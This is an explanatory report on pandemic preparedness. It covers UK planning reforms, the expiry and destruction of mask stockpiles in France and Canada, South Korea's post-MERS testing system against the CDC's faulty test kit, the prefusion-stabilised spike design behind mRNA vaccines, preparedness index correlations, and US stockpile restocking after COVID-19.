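The government has accepted much of this criticism. In September 2020 the health department acknowledged that it might have been able to start building testing systems sooner if it had studied Asian countries' responses earlier. The 2022 risk assessment included more general pandemic scenarios, and the Cabinet Office's current worst case is a respiratory pandemic of any kind, although the figures have barely changed. The new scenario still assumes that half the population falls ill and that, of those, 4% need hospital care and 2.5% die, which gives about 840,000 deaths. It also still assumes that nobody tries to slow the disease. The scenario is a reasonable warning of what could happen, provided planners don't treat those deaths as inevitable again.

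Hallett's first report, in July 2024, recommended that the government assess a range of scenarios, hold a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years, and publish each exercise's findings within three months. The UK government promised a new strategy in response. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Module Reports* page lists four more reports since then. The one on political decisions was published in November 2025, and those on healthcare, vaccines and treatments, and procurement were published between March and July 2026.

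In autumn 2025 the government held Exercise Pegasus, which Pharmacy Business' *£1 billion invested in health protection as new Pandemic Strategy published* describes as the largest pandemic simulation in UK history. It involved thousands of participants from every part of the UK, and its designers chose a scenario unlike previous pandemics. Early findings went into the new strategy. According to ADPH's *Pandemic Preparedness strategy published* (2026), the full report was not due until winter 2026, roughly a year after the exercise and well beyond the three months Hallett recommended.

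The health department published the new strategy in March 2026. It covers five routes of infection: through the air, by mouth, by touch, through blood or sex, and through carriers such as mosquitoes. The government intends to write and test response plans for each route in advance. The strategy also makes containing early cases an explicit aim. As part of about £1 billion of spending on health protection, the government is expanding its ability to test the whole population. As written, the strategy corrects both the earlier focus on influenza and the assumption that spread is unstoppable. However, the department is working towards 2030, and Hallett's procurement report calls for more urgency.

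The stockpile's design has improved more than its upkeep. England now stores its protective equipment in several accessible warehouses, plans for all five routes of infection, and requires the company that buys the equipment to cover social care. But the stockpiles in England, Wales and Northern Ireland were below target in December 2024, and again in June and September 2025. The health department has not committed to replacing stock that is within three months of expiry. In April 2025, orders for gloves still took a year to arrive.

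## French and Canadian masks that expired and were thrown away

Britain let some of its respirators expire in storage, and France let most of its national mask reserve expire. The French state owned about 1.7 billion masks in 2009 but had fewer than 100 million usable ones at the end of 2019. The United States, by contrast, used its masks in a pandemic but failed to replace them. Canada threw away far fewer masks than France, but internal auditors had been warning its stockpile managers for a decade.

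### How the French reserve shrank

France built its mask reserve in the mid-2000s because of H5N1 bird flu. The health ministry wanted a billion surgical masks for patients and their households, and a billion FFP2 masks (a European respirator grade similar to the American N95) for health workers and other exposed staff such as police officers. Planners assumed that up to 30% of the population would fall ill and that each patient would receive a box of 50 surgical masks.

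France's stockpile held about 1 billion surgical masks and 700 million FFP2s in 2009, according to the Senate inquiry report *Rapport fait au nom de la commission d'enquête* (Deroche, Jomier and Vermeillet, 2020). The health ministry's reply to Ciotti (2020), in *Nombre de masques dits chirurgicaux*, put the surgical masks at 813 million at the end of that year. The 1 billion figure was probably the stock before the H1N1 pandemic began.

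The table shows the stock at the end of each year, in millions of masks, according to a separate inquiry by the lower house of parliament, the Assemblée nationale. "Usable" excludes masks that had expired or that officials had rejected after testing.

| Year | FFP2 masks | Surgical masks held | Surgical masks usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 483 | 730 | 730 |
| 2014 | 308 | 758 | 758 |
| 2015 | 75 | 734 | 734 |
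| 2017 | 0.7 | 754 | 754 |
| 2018 | under 0.1 | 735 | 122 |
| 2019 | 0 | 535 | 97 |

The number of usable surgical masks appears to fall suddenly in 2018 partly because officials got the test results that year. Many of the masks had probably been substandard for some time.

The H1N1 pandemic had weakened political support for the reserve. It was milder than feared, and critics accused the government of overspending. Users returned all but 48 million of the 180 million FFP2 masks the state distributed. Francis Delon, who then headed the SGDSN, the prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security, told MPs that later ministers saw less political risk in doing too little than in doing too much. The value of the state's whole medical stockpile fell from €992 million at the end of 2010 to €158 million in 2019. France's Court of Auditors found chronic under-investment in the years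 before 2020, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Les faiblesses de Santé publique France compensées en partie par la pandémie*.

### Leaving FFP2 masks to employers

In 2011 France's public health advisory council recommended FFP2 masks for a narrower group, mainly health workers, but it also advised the state to keep a stock of them. In January 2012 Jean-Yves Grall, the director general of health, proposed buying no more until 2014, which was reasonable because the state had about 500 million in store. The minister's office agreed, but nobody restarted the purchases. Between 2010 and 2016 the state destroyed about 830 million expired FFP2s.

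Officials later justified this with a policy paper that the SGDSN issued in May 2013, which left each employer to decide whether to stock masks for its staff. The health ministry took the paper to cover hospitals, care homes and self-employed doctors. Delon, who led the SGDSN when it issued the paper, told MPs that it did not cover health workers. Claire Landais, who led the SGDSN from 2018 to 2020, agreed, but Louis Gautier, who led it in between, thought it did.

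Whichever reading was right, the policy could protect health workers only if their employers knew about it and bought masks. The public hospitals' federation had heard of it, but groups representing private hospitals, laboratories, self-employed doctors and pharmacists told MPs that nobody had informed them. The ministry did not require hospitals to report how many masks they had, and found out only in early 2020. Hospitals in most regions then had more than 30 days' supply, but those in three regions had less than 15 days' supply, including Grand Est, where the first wave was especially severe. Most health professionals outside hospitals had no minimum stock of FFP2s.

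### Testing and burning the surgical masks

Most of the surgical masks, 613 million, dated from the mid-2000s and had no expiry date. In 2014 a new European standard set a limit on the bacteria a mask could carry. Benoît Vallet, Grall's successor, asked that year whether laboratories could test the old masks, but did not formally request the tests until April 2017. Vallet told senators that officials had wanted to move the stock to a new central warehouse first, but the move ended in March 2016, so it explains only part of the delay. Santé publique France, the agency that managed the stockpile, then took ten months to sign a contract with Centexbel, a Belgian testing centre.

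The results arrived in September 2018. Centexbel had tested product lines that made up about 80% of the old masks and found that they did not meet the standard, particularly for bacterial filtration and ease of breathing. On 3 October François Bourdillon, the agency's director, advised the ministry to treat all 613 million as unusable. That left 99 million masks, 63 million of which would expire in 2019.

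Jérôme Salomon, who had replaced Vallet, ordered the agency to destroy the rejected masks. He asked it to buy 50 million new ones, and another 50 million if it had money left over from buying vaccines. The first 50 million would not have replaced all the masks due to expire the following year. The agency did not place the order, eventually for 100 million masks, until the summer of 2019. By the end of December it had received 33 million. The stockpile then held 97 million usable masks, a third of them in children's sizes.

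Meanwhile, the agency had burned 252 million of the old masks. A fire at a chemical plant near the incinerator interrupted the burning in September 2019, when 362 million were left. Government laboratories retested the remaining masks in April 2020 and found that they still filtered airborne particles almost as well as when new, according to Marisol Touraine, health minister from 2012 to 2017. The government then used some of them as non-medical masks. Some boxes had gone mouldy, so not all of the burned masks would have been fit to wear. But a mask that fails a medical standard can still be much better than no mask, and the agency could have waited for the replacements before burning the old ones.

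### What officials knew and how they defended themselves

Salomon knew the state of the reserve 15 months before the pandemic. Deroche and colleagues found that Agnès Buzyn, the health minister, learned of the shortage only on 24 January 2020, and that Bourdillon's successor learned of it the same month. Touraine told MPs that she had refused to shrink the stock and had left 754 million masks. Her claim is true of the surgical masks, but most of them were the old ones that Centexbel later rejected, and nearly all the FFP2s disappeared while she was minister.

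In his defence, Salomon argued that a "dormant" reserve, which sits in a warehouse until it expires, is wasteful. He preferred a small "buffer" stock that the state could quickly top up with new orders. A buffer makes sense if factories can deliver, but the ministry had little evidence that they could. Only one manufacturer answered its survey. With 12 weeks' notice in an emergency, that company could make 8.2 million surgical masks a month, and France could have 15% of them, or about 1.2 million. By September 2019 the ministry had also tried and failed to reserve production of influenza antivirals, because one supplier had cancelled a large order and the other refused to take part.

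The ministry also had expert advice that supported a bigger reserve. In 2018 a panel chaired by Jean-Paul Stahl, an infectious disease specialist, estimated that a pandemic would require a billion surgical masks. Emails obtained by the Senate show that Salomon objected to the panel's report in February 2019 because readers might conclude that the stock should be about that size. Bourdillon at first refused to change the report, but removed every reference to a specific stock size before the agency published it in May.

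The senators overstated the evidence when they concluded that the panel had originally recommended stockpiling a billion masks. The first version also called the billion a "need", and Stahl told MPs that the panel had not recommended a stock size. The emails are still damaging, because Salomon had ordered only 50 million masks four months earlier and wrote that he wanted to avoid hasty decisions that could cause difficulties, including with the budget.

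Bourdillon thought another explanation was that several people involved in the decision did not really believe masks were useful for the general public (Le Quotidien du Médecin, *L'ex-patron de Santé publique France déplore que des décideurs n'aient pas cru*).

The officials' side eventually won in court. Conseil d'État's *Ministre de la santé et de la prévention c/ consorts F* (2025), a ruling by France's highest administrative court, overturned a 2023 appeal judgment that had found the state at fault for keeping too few masks. The judges reasoned that a shortage discovered later does not prove a breach of duty, and that a state has limited resources to spend on any one threat. They were deciding whether a patient's family could claim compensation, so the ruling is weak evidence that 100 million masks was a sensible number. That stock was enough for 2 million patients under the planners'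 own formula, and they expected ten times as many.

### Canada's discarded masks

Canada's National Emergency Strategic Stockpile is a federal reserve that supports the provinces and territories. In 2019 the government closed the stockpile's warehouse in Regina and threw away about 2 million masks and 440,000 gloves. It had bought them in 2009, and the manufacturer's limit was five years, according to the Public Health Agency of Canada's briefing note *National Emergency Strategic Stockpile (NESS) Management* (2021). An agency official told MPs that staff would have moved any acceptable masks to another warehouse (parliamentary record, openparliament.ca). This is a fair defence of the disposal, but it doesn't explain why the agency kept the masks for five years after they expired rather than letting hospitals use them while they were still good.

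The Regina story also understates the losses. Public Health Agency of Canada's *Response to MP Green Motion* (2021) lists 4.5 million N95s thrown away in 2018 and 0.8 million in 2019, along with 2.4 million surgical masks over the two years. News reports said the agency discarded 2 million N95s from Regina in 2019, which is more than the 0.8 million listed for that year. The agency may have recorded some of the Regina masks in 2018, or the 2 million may have included surgical masks.

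Keeping the discarded N95s would not have solved Canada's shortage. They equalled about 7% of the 74 million respirators the stockpile held in March 2021, after a year of emergency buying. In March 2020, an agency email warned that requests for N95s "far exceed our stockpile", according to openparliament.ca, which records an MP later reading the email out in committee.

The more serious criticism is of how the agency managed the stockpile. In May 2021, the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Securing Personal Protective Equipment and Medical Devices* concluded that the agency was less prepared than it could have been because it had not fixed long-standing problems with its systems and practices. Internal audits had pointed these out since at least 2010. According to openparliament.ca, Harpreet Kochhar, the agency's president, told MPs that the agency had responded with a policy framework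 and a plan that ranked types of product. But it began using a long-term national model of supply and demand only in August 2020. Without a forecast of demand, it had little basis for deciding how many masks to hold.

### Stock rotation

The usual remedy for expiry is rotation, which means passing the oldest goods to hospitals and buying new ones. France's advisory council recommended this for masks in 2011, and Stahl's panel later suggested releasing them a year before expiry.

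Suppose France wants to hold 100 million masks that last five years. If the state sends each mask to hospitals after four years, it has to buy 25 million new ones a year. If it instead keeps masks in storage until they expire, it has to buy only 20 million a year, but it also burns 20 million old ones. Rotating the stock therefore requires buying more masks but wastes none, provided hospitals would otherwise have bought those 25 million themselves.

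That condition limits how large a rotating reserve can be:

largest rotating reserve = ordinary yearly use × years each item spends in storage

If French hospitals ordinarily used 100 million masks a year (an assumed figure), they could keep a reserve of 400 million fresh. A reserve of a billion would release 250 million a year, 150 million more than the hospitals used. The state could instead rotate 400 million through hospitals and store the other 600 million until they expired, but it would then have to burn and replace 120 million a year.

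French officials did not always match purchases to shelf life. Grall described a target of a billion masks with 100 million replaced each year, which works only if a mask lasts at least ten years. If masks last five years, those purchases would sustain a stock of half a billion. The ministry's 2019 plan to buy 20 million a year for a stock of 100 million fits a five-year life exactly, but leaves hospitals no time to use the masks before they expire.

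Rotation also requires masks of different ages. France had bought most of its surgical masks within a few years and ordered none between July 2013 and July 2019, so they aged together. In an answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the health ministry said it had considered rotation after H1N1 but could not introduce it, mainly because of legal obstacles.

### Extending shelf life

Testing can reduce the need for rotation by showing that goods last past their labelled expiry dates. France's FFP2 masks originally had a three-year shelf life. Manufacturers studied the masks at the government's request and extended the shelf life to five years, which cut the number that had to be replaced each year in a stock of 700 million from 233 million to 140 million.

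During the 2020 shortage, France's labour ministry allowed people to use FFP2s for up to 24 months after expiry, according to a later answer published by the Assemblée nationale. The masks had to have been stored in suitable conditions, and users had to check their appearance, elastic straps and fit. This helped organisations that still had old masks, but it could not have saved the state's own reserve. The last FFP2s in that reserve arrived in 2011, so even with a five-year life and two extra years, they would have expired by the end of 2018. A longer extension might have been safe, because much older American respirators performed well in filtration tests, but officials would have needed to test the French masks before destroying them.

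### What both countries have changed

France again holds a large reserve of masks. In an answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the health ministry reported about 1.3 billion masks, 70% of them surgical, and said it now buys regularly and manages the stock "dynamically". Since August 2020 it has also had a computer system for monitoring hospitals' supplies of protective equipment.

The new reserve is much larger than the one hospitals could rotate in the example. If each mask spent four years in storage, the state would have to find users for 325 million masks a year. In late 2022 it destroyed 100 million expired masks that it had bought from China early in the pandemic. French manufacturers say they have kept only 20% of their production capacity, so the state may again have trouble finding domestic suppliers in an emergency.

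In April 2020 Canadian Prime Minister Justin Trudeau promised to send stockpiled supplies to front-line workers before they expired and then replace them, according to Plant's *Trudeau promises stockpile policies overhaul to prevent waste* (2020). The government then bought more than 4 billion items and distributed just over half before demand collapsed. Western Standard reported that the stockpile contained 64 million expired items on 22 December 2025. Recycling and disposal cut that to about 21 million by the end of January 2026, and the agency is now trying to get rid of its surplus.

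## Preparations that did fit COVID-19: South Korean testing and coronavirus vaccine research

Two preparations worked well in early 2020. South Korea had a way to approve new laboratory tests and get them into hospitals within days, and researchers in the United States had worked out how to design a coronavirus vaccine. Both came out of work on MERS, another coronavirus disease. Neither was a stockpile that could expire, but both would have decayed if the people involved had moved on to other things.

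### What South Korea changed after MERS

In May 2015 a businessman who had just returned from Bahrain fell ill and went to three South Korean hospitals, where nobody suspected MERS. The outbreak that followed infected 186 people and killed 38. *Biodefense and emergency use authorization* (Kim, 2022), which compares Korean and American emergency rules, attributes 153 of the cases to five patients, one of whom infected 85 people. The virus spread mainly in hospitals, so promptly testing any of those five might have prevented many infections.

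MERS testing was slow because at first only the national disease control agency could do it. *Optimal Timing for Expanding Diagnostic Laboratories, South Korea* (Park, Kim and Lee, 2025) describes how the agency, now called the KDCA, brought in 17 regional laboratories on 30 May, five commercial laboratories on 3 June and 40 hospitals on 6 June. New cases were falling by then, but the number of tests kept rising because the laboratories had not been able to meet the earlier demand. Hospitals also had no approved MERS test, so they had to use products sold only for research, and it took time to find out which were accurate.

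After the outbreak the government created an emergency authorisation that lets laboratories use test kits before normal approval. The agency formed a standing group with private laboratory specialists. It also opened an operations centre that monitors infectious diseases around the clock and regularly runs outbreak simulations, according to *Experiences and Lessons Learned from COVID-19 Pandemic Management*, which compares South Korea with four central European countries. New laws let contact tracers get infected people's phone location and card payment records, and required officials to publish information about an outbreak. In 2015 people had not known which hospitals were safe. The tracing powers considerably reduced patients' privacy, and some countries would not accept them.

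The agency first used the authorisation rule in 2016, during the international emergency over Zika, a virus spread by mosquitoes. Getting test kits authorised and private laboratories running took about 60 days.

### From the first case to mass testing

On 17 December 2019, about two dozen South Korean specialists worked through an imaginary outbreak in which a family catches an unidentified pneumonia on a trip to China. RNZ's *South Korean emergency exercise led to faster Covid-19 response* (2020), a Reuters report, says South Korea's disease control agency had a testing method by 4 January and began testing suspected patients on 9 January. The new virus's genetic sequence was not published until 10 January, so this was presumably a general method for identifying an unfamiliar virus, not yet a specific test for COVID-19.

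South Korea found its first case on 20 January. The KDCA soon taught its testing method to the regional laboratories, which together could then test up to 2,000 people a day. On 27 January, with four known cases in the country, officials called representatives of more than 20 companies away from their New Year holidays to a meeting at Seoul's railway station. The officials promised quick approval for a working test, The Japan Times (2020) reported. Two days later the KDCA published its own test method as a guide for the companies.

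The table compares what happened next with events in the United States, using dates and figures from Kim, Park and colleagues, and The Japan Times.

| 2020 | South Korea | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January | First case | First case |
| 4 February | First company's test authorised | CDC's test authorised |
| 7–8 February | 47 hospitals and laboratories start testing | Laboratories complain that the CDC's test doesn't work |
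| 25 February | Over 35,000 people tested | 425 people tested |
| 29 February | Drive-through test centres operating | FDA lets laboratories use their own tests before it has reviewed them |
| Mid-March | Over 290,000 people tested | About 60,000 tests done |

The KDCA had private laboratories working within 10 days of inviting applications, a sixth of the time it had needed for Zika. By early March, South Korea could do 20,000 tests a day. By the middle of the month, it had tested about 30 times as many people per capita as the United States.

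Most of the new laboratories were ready before South Korea's first large outbreak. On 18 February the agency reported a case linked to a church in the city of Daegu, and two days later it began testing the church's roughly 9,000 local members. About 40% were infected. New cases nationwide peaked at about 900 a day around the end of February and fell below 100 by mid-March.

### Why the American test failed

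The United States authorised its first test on the same day as South Korea, but it lost time afterwards because the CDC was its only supplier and the CDC's test was faulty.

These tests use PCR, which copies a chosen stretch of genetic material until there is enough to detect. Short pieces of DNA called primers mark where the copying should begin, and a probe lights up when copying happens. The CDC's kit tested for three stretches of the virus's genetic material, called N1, N2 and N3. The CDC's own investigation, *Analysis of the initial lot of the CDC 2019-Novel Coronavirus (2019-nCoV)* (Lee, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021), found that N3 gave a positive signal in 97% of samples containing only water, because its probe stuck to one of its primers. N1 did so in 2%, because a CDC laboratory had contaminated the material with synthetic viral DNA. The designers had meant N3, the most general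 part of the test, to recognise other SARS-like viruses too, so that the test would still work if the new virus mutated.

The CDC's extensive experience in making tests was with influenza. HHS Office of Inspector General's *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023) found that the influenza laboratory produced a test every year and had written procedures for manufacturing it. The laboratory responsible for MERS and SARS had two or three scientists, a budget of $200,000 to $300,000 a year, and no procedures for making test kits. Its lead scientist asked for about 20 extra people, mainly from the influenza division, and got about 13, some of them part-time. The team wrote its procedures as it went along, produced four different versions of the quality checks, and shipped kits before the checks were complete.

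Even so, the CDC had a working kit by late February, faster than it had produced tests for earlier diseases. The delay did so much damage because other laboratories could not provide tests in the meantime. Once the health department declared an emergency on 31 January, hospitals and universities needed FDA authorisation to use tests they had developed themselves. Stephen Hahn, the head of the FDA, defended the caution by arguing that "wildly inaccurate" results would be worse than no tests.

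Hahn had a point, because even a test that the FDA had authorised was faulty, and hundreds of untried tests might have included worse ones. But South Korea checked quality without waiting for clinical trials. The agency compared each company's kit with its own method, accepted only those that performed at least as well, and let a laboratory start work only after its staff had passed a proficiency test. Officials also cross-checked early results.

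Kim traces the difference to the origins of the two countries' rules. Congress wrote the American emergency rule after the anthrax letters, mainly to get drugs and vaccines to people who had been exposed, whereas the Korean government wrote its rule after MERS, to find infected people. This helps explain why American officials had thought less about mass testing, but it doesn't explain the whole delay, since the American rule did cover tests. South Korea's decision to use several manufacturers probably mattered more. If one kit had failed as the CDC's did, laboratories could have switched to another.

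### How a MERS vaccine design became a COVID-19 vaccine

Coronaviruses enter human cells using the spike protein on their surface. The spike is compact before entry and springs into a longer shape as the virus fuses with the cell. To stop an infection, antibodies have to recognise the compact shape, because once the spike has changed it is probably too late. But the compact shape is unstable, so a vaccine made from the natural protein may train the immune system partly to recognise the longer shape instead.

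Researchers had already faced this problem with respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), a common cause of lung infections in babies, and had found that locking its fusion protein in the early shape made a better vaccine. In 2017 they reported a way to do the same for coronaviruses. Working on MERS and on HKU1, a coronavirus that usually causes colds, they replaced two neighbouring amino acids (the building blocks of proteins) with proline at the point where the spike bends. Proline is stiff and keeps the bend from straightening. Corbett, Edwards and colleagues (2020) report in *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccine Design Enabled by Prototype Pathogen Preparedness* that the altered MERS spike produced a stronger immune response than the natural one, and at lower doses.

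Substituting two prolines at the same positions also stabilised the SARS spike. The three viruses naturally have different amino acids there, so this was useful evidence that the change would work on a new relative.

The researchers then needed a quick way to manufacture the protein. Growing it in cells for a clinical trial typically takes more than a year, mostly to prepare the cells. Messenger RNA (mRNA) avoids this step because it carries instructions that the recipient's cells follow to make the protein. Manufacturers wrap the mRNA in tiny fat particles so it can enter cells. To make a vaccine against a different virus, they change the mRNA sequence and keep most of the process. Before the pandemic, the US National Institutes of Health and the company Moderna had tested an mRNA vaccine for the stabilised MERS spike, and it protected mice from an otherwise lethal infection.

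When Chinese scientists' sequence of the new virus became public on 10 January 2020, the American team already knew how to alter its spike protein. Within a day they had found the matching positions, 986 and 987, and substituted the prolines on a computer. Within five days Moderna had begun making the vaccine for a clinical trial, while laboratory and animal tests went on. The first volunteer received a dose on 16 March, 66 days after the sequence appeared.

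Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, which was similar to Moderna's, on 2 December, day 327. The FDA authorised Moderna's on 18 December, day 343. About four-fifths of Moderna's 343 days came after the first injection, during trials and regulatory review, which the earlier research could do little to shorten. The research mainly shortened the stage before the first injection, which would probably have taken more than a year for a conventional protein vaccine.

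Corbett and colleagues include the inventors of the design and several Moderna employees, so they had reasons to emphasise its importance. But other companies' choices support their view. According to *Stabilizing Prefusion SARS-CoV-2 Spike by Destabilizing the Postfusion Conformation*, all but one of the clinically approved vaccines based on the spike alone used the two prolines or a version with more changes. The exception, the Oxford University and AstraZeneca vaccine carried by a chimpanzee virus, used the natural spike and also worked, so the stabilised design was helpful but not essential.

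MERS still has no approved vaccine. *A stabilized MERS-CoV spike ferritin nanoparticle vaccine*, published in February 2026, reports 2,627 confirmed cases and 947 deaths since 2012. Someone judging the research in 2019 by its results against MERS would have concluded that it had not yet protected any patients.

### What carried over

Three things could explain why these preparations transferred to COVID-19: the new threat was closely related to the old one, the method could accept new inputs, or people were using the institutions regularly.

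The close relationship between the viruses mattered much more for the vaccine than for the tests. The two prolines would not have helped against an influenza virus, but a PCR test can detect almost any virus once its sequence is known. The KDCA's practice run had been on Zika, which is not a coronavirus, and Park and colleagues credit the Zika procedures with cutting the set-up time from 60 days to 10. MERS gave Korean officials a reason to prepare, because it showed that they might have to stop a respiratory disease through testing, tracing and isolation, without a drug or vaccine.

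PCR tests needed only new primers and probes to detect the new virus, just as the mRNA vaccine needed only a new sequence. But the US CDC also used PCR and designed a test within weeks, so the method can't explain why South Korea did better at testing. For vaccines, using mRNA probably made the biggest difference to speed, because even a perfect spike design would have taken far longer to reach trial volunteers as a conventional protein vaccine.

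Regular use best explains the gap in testing. South Korea had run its authorisation process in a real emergency, worked with private laboratories between outbreaks, and rehearsed weeks before the first case. The CDC's coronavirus laboratory was set up for research rather than making test kits, although other CDC staff made a kit every year. The vaccine researchers had been working on coronavirus spikes for years, and Moderna was already making mRNA for experimental vaccines. But Moderna had never brought a product to market, so it had far less experience in manufacturing than in research.

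### Preparedness scores and COVID-19 deaths

The Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019, tried to measure the preparedness of 195 countries. It scored them on how well they could prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, and on their health systems, compliance with international norms and exposure to biological risks. The United States ranked first and the United Kingdom second, and both then had very large numbers of COVID-19 deaths.

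Most early studies found that the index had predicted badly. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* compared deaths per million in the first half of 2020 with scores from the index and from the Joint External Evaluation, a voluntary review organised by the World Health Organization. The correlations were weak, at 0.31 for the index and 0.37 for the reviews, and countries with higher scores tended to have slightly more deaths, not fewer.

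Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that the correlation between preparedness scores and death rates in the main European Union countries and the UK reversed over time. Early in the pandemic, higher scores went with higher death rates (a correlation of 0.52). By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 higher scores went with lower death rates (−0.55). The virus may have reached well-connected, high-scoring countries sooner, which could explain the early result. The later result is hard to credit to preparedness alone, because by July 2021 countries also differed in how many people they had vaccinated.

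Differences in how completely countries record deaths also distort the comparison. Suppose a high-scoring country loses 1,000 people per million and records 90% of those deaths, while a low-scoring country loses 1,500 per million and records 40%. The official figures are 900 and 600, so the first country's death rate appears 50% higher when it is actually a third lower. Age distorts the comparison in the same direction, because COVID-19 is far more dangerous for old people and high-scoring countries tend to be richer and have older populations.

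*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* corrected for both problems, comparing countries of similar income 300 days after their first cases. The table shows how the death rate changed with each 10% increase in the index.

| Measure of deaths | Change in death rate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| As reported | 3% higher | 7% lower to 14% higher |
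| Corrected for under-reporting | 7% lower | 17% lower to 4% higher |
| Also adjusted for age | 10% lower | 19% lower to no change |

The adjusted result is more believable than the raw one because it removes two known biases and mostly covers the months before vaccination. But it only just reaches statistical significance, and the correction for missing deaths is an estimate. The link was stronger for the detection scores from the WHO reviews, which fits South Korea's experience.

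None of this shows that the United States and Britain deserved the top two rankings. Even with an average benefit of 10% across many countries, particular countries can do much worse than their scores suggested. A country can also score well for plans and laboratories that don't suit the next disease, or that its leaders don't use. Britain had a national pandemic plan, and the United States had some of the best laboratories in the world.

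### Was South Korea just lucky?

South Korea had prepared for a repeat of its last outbreak, just as the United States had prepared for another anthrax attack and Britain for another influenza pandemic. COVID-19 happened to resemble the outbreak South Korea had prepared for. One can argue that its officials were therefore no wiser than those in other countries, and that praising them is hindsight. Lee Sang-won, one of the experts who led the December 2019 exercise, told Reuters that the match between the exercise and reality was "blind luck".

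The timing was certainly a fluke, but the subject was less of one, because Lee's team knew about SARS and MERS and had been worrying about another coronavirus. Other governments had the same information, and Britain had even rehearsed a MERS outbreak in Exercise Alice.

A fairer test of preparation is how much of it would have been useful against a different threat. South Korea's testing system does fairly well on this test, because it had already worked for Zika. Mass testing would still have helped doctors in an influenza pandemic, but contact tracers would have struggled to keep up. The system would have been nearly useless against anthrax. The Korean emergency rule covered only medical devices such as test kits, so it could not authorise an unlicensed drug or vaccine. It therefore suited the first months of COVID-19 but not the end of 2020, when vaccines also needed authorising. Kim notes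 that South Korea was substantially slower than the United States to authorise the new vaccines for mass use.

The vaccine researchers had a better answer to the charge of luck, because they treated MERS as a prototype, a well-studied virus whose lessons should apply to its whole family. Corbett and colleagues count 24 other virus families known to infect people and propose studying them in the same way. This approach has some earlier support, since *Promoting versatile vaccine development for emerging pandemics* reports that research on yellow fever, dengue and related viruses sped up work on Zika vaccines. But some viruses will be harder than coronaviruses. A fast way to make vaccines is of limited use when nobody knows what to put in them, and researchers had HIV's sequence for decades before 2020 without producing a vaccine.

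### Other explanations for South Korea's success

Geography may have helped South Korea. Its only land border is closed, so nearly all travellers arrive by air or sea, where officials can screen them. But its closeness to China and the heavy trade and tourism between the two countries also made it vulnerable to early spread (Brookings, 2021). Many Koreans were already used to wearing masks against dust and air pollution, according to *The Evolution of Vigilance and Its Atrophy Preceding the COVID-19 Global Pandemic*.

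The concentration of the first wave probably helped too. About three-quarters of the infections found by mid-March were in Daegu, many of them among members of one church, whom officials could identify and test. Tracers would have struggled much more if the same number of cases had been scattered around the country among people with no known connection.

The effect of politics is harder to separate from the effect of preparation. Critics had attacked President Park Geun-hye's government for its slow and secretive response to MERS, and disease control officials adopted the motto "never again". This helps explain why they summoned the test makers when the country had only four cases. Officials elsewhere could copy the Korean rules and still wait too long because they had not been through the same embarrassment. *COVID-19 in South Korea* reports that many experts considered the post-MERS reforms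 inadequate, partly because the government had not built the planned specialist hospitals for infectious diseases.

Later waves suggest the system had limits. Testing and tracing brought a second wave under control in August 2020. In December a larger and more dispersed outbreak began as a tired public relaxed its precautions, and it took longer to control. Exemplars in Global Health, a programme that studies countries with good results, notes that until late 2020 South Korea had managed without closing businesses or ordering people to stay at home. By February 2022 the country could do about 850,000 tests a day, but the Omicron variant still spread too quickly for tracers to contain. By then, however, most South Koreans had been vaccinated.

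## Restocking the US stockpile after COVID-19

In 2020 and 2021 the United States filled its stockpile with the equipment it had just run short of. That made up for years of neglect, but the new supplies could go unreplaced, as the 2006 masks did after they too were bought with emergency money. Restocking corrects the earlier errors only if officials maintain the supplies and also prepare for threats that masks and ventilators wouldn't help with.

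### What the relief money bought

ASPR committed about $10.6 billion of COVID-19 relief money to the stockpile in those two fiscal years. GAO found that $6.1 billion of it went to supplies for the stockpile's own inventory, and about 90% of that went to ventilators and protective equipment. The other $4.5 billion paid for transport, storage, goods sent straight to the states, and companies that managed stock for the government.

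The table gives GAO's inventory figures in millions of items. Officials set the 90-day goals during the pandemic.

| Item | December 2019 | February 2022 | 90-day goal | Share of goal held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gloves | 16.9 | 4,300 | 4,500 | 96% |
| N95 respirators | 12.6 | 626 | 300 | 209% |
| Surgical masks | 30.8 | 412 | 400 | 103% |
| Gowns and coveralls | 4.8 | 79 | 265 | 30% |
| Eye protection | 5.8 | 19.5 | 18 | 108% |
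| Ventilators | 0.019 | 0.158 | 0.168 | 94% |

The N95 goal works out to 100 million respirators a month, about twice what Americans used in the spring of 2020, when hospitals were rationing them, and a third of what the stockpile's acting director expected a full-scale influenza pandemic to require. A reserve of that size would spare hospitals the worst of the rationing, but staff still could not change respirators between patients.

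ASPR also bought medicines for patients on ventilators, such as sedatives. It wanted the stockpile to hold 21 finished drugs. The stockpile held eight of them in 2019 and 20 by March 2022, which removed one bottleneck in using the ventilators. ASPR had also planned to store the active ingredients of 25 drugs, but dropped the plan after a change of administration. President Trump ordered a reserve of drug ingredients in August 2025, and it began operating that December, according to ASPR's budget request for fiscal year 2027, *Justification of Estimates for Appropriations Committee* (2026).

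### What happened to the new supplies

In January 2022 the White House began giving the public 400 million N95s from the stockpile. GAO's count of 626 million is from February, during the giveaway, so as few as 226 million could have been left afterwards, not counting new purchases. Giving respirators away was better than letting them expire, but the stockpile had no legal power to sell ageing goods, so it earned nothing towards replacements. ASPR told GAO that it had asked Congress for permission to sell stock and keep the proceeds.

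The stockpile is expensive to maintain. In 2022 ASPR was planning a five-year contract to store and maintain its ventilators for about $111 million a year, or roughly $700 per ventilator. Replacing 300 million N95s as they expire would cost about another $105 million a year at Ellis's prices, if they last five years. Together, these would use more than a fifth of a $1 billion budget that also has to cover supplies such as gloves and vaccines. One official told GAO that only two people in the responsible branch were experts in protective equipment.

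ASPR has since cut back on storage. In fiscal year 2025 it closed two warehouses that had held protective equipment and one for ultra-cold products, which freed almost $38 million that year and an estimated $48 million the next. ASPR's account of the closures omits how much equipment the warehouses had held and where it went. In 2025 ASPR also ended its 12-hour push packages and its federal medical stations (sets of supplies for temporary wards).

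ASPR's *Sustaining the Stockpile* still lists ventilators and protective equipment among the stockpile's contents, and ASPR's *Stockpile Responses* records that the stockpile supplied protective equipment during the bird flu outbreak of 2024–25. This is modest evidence that the COVID-19 purchases are useful against other diseases.

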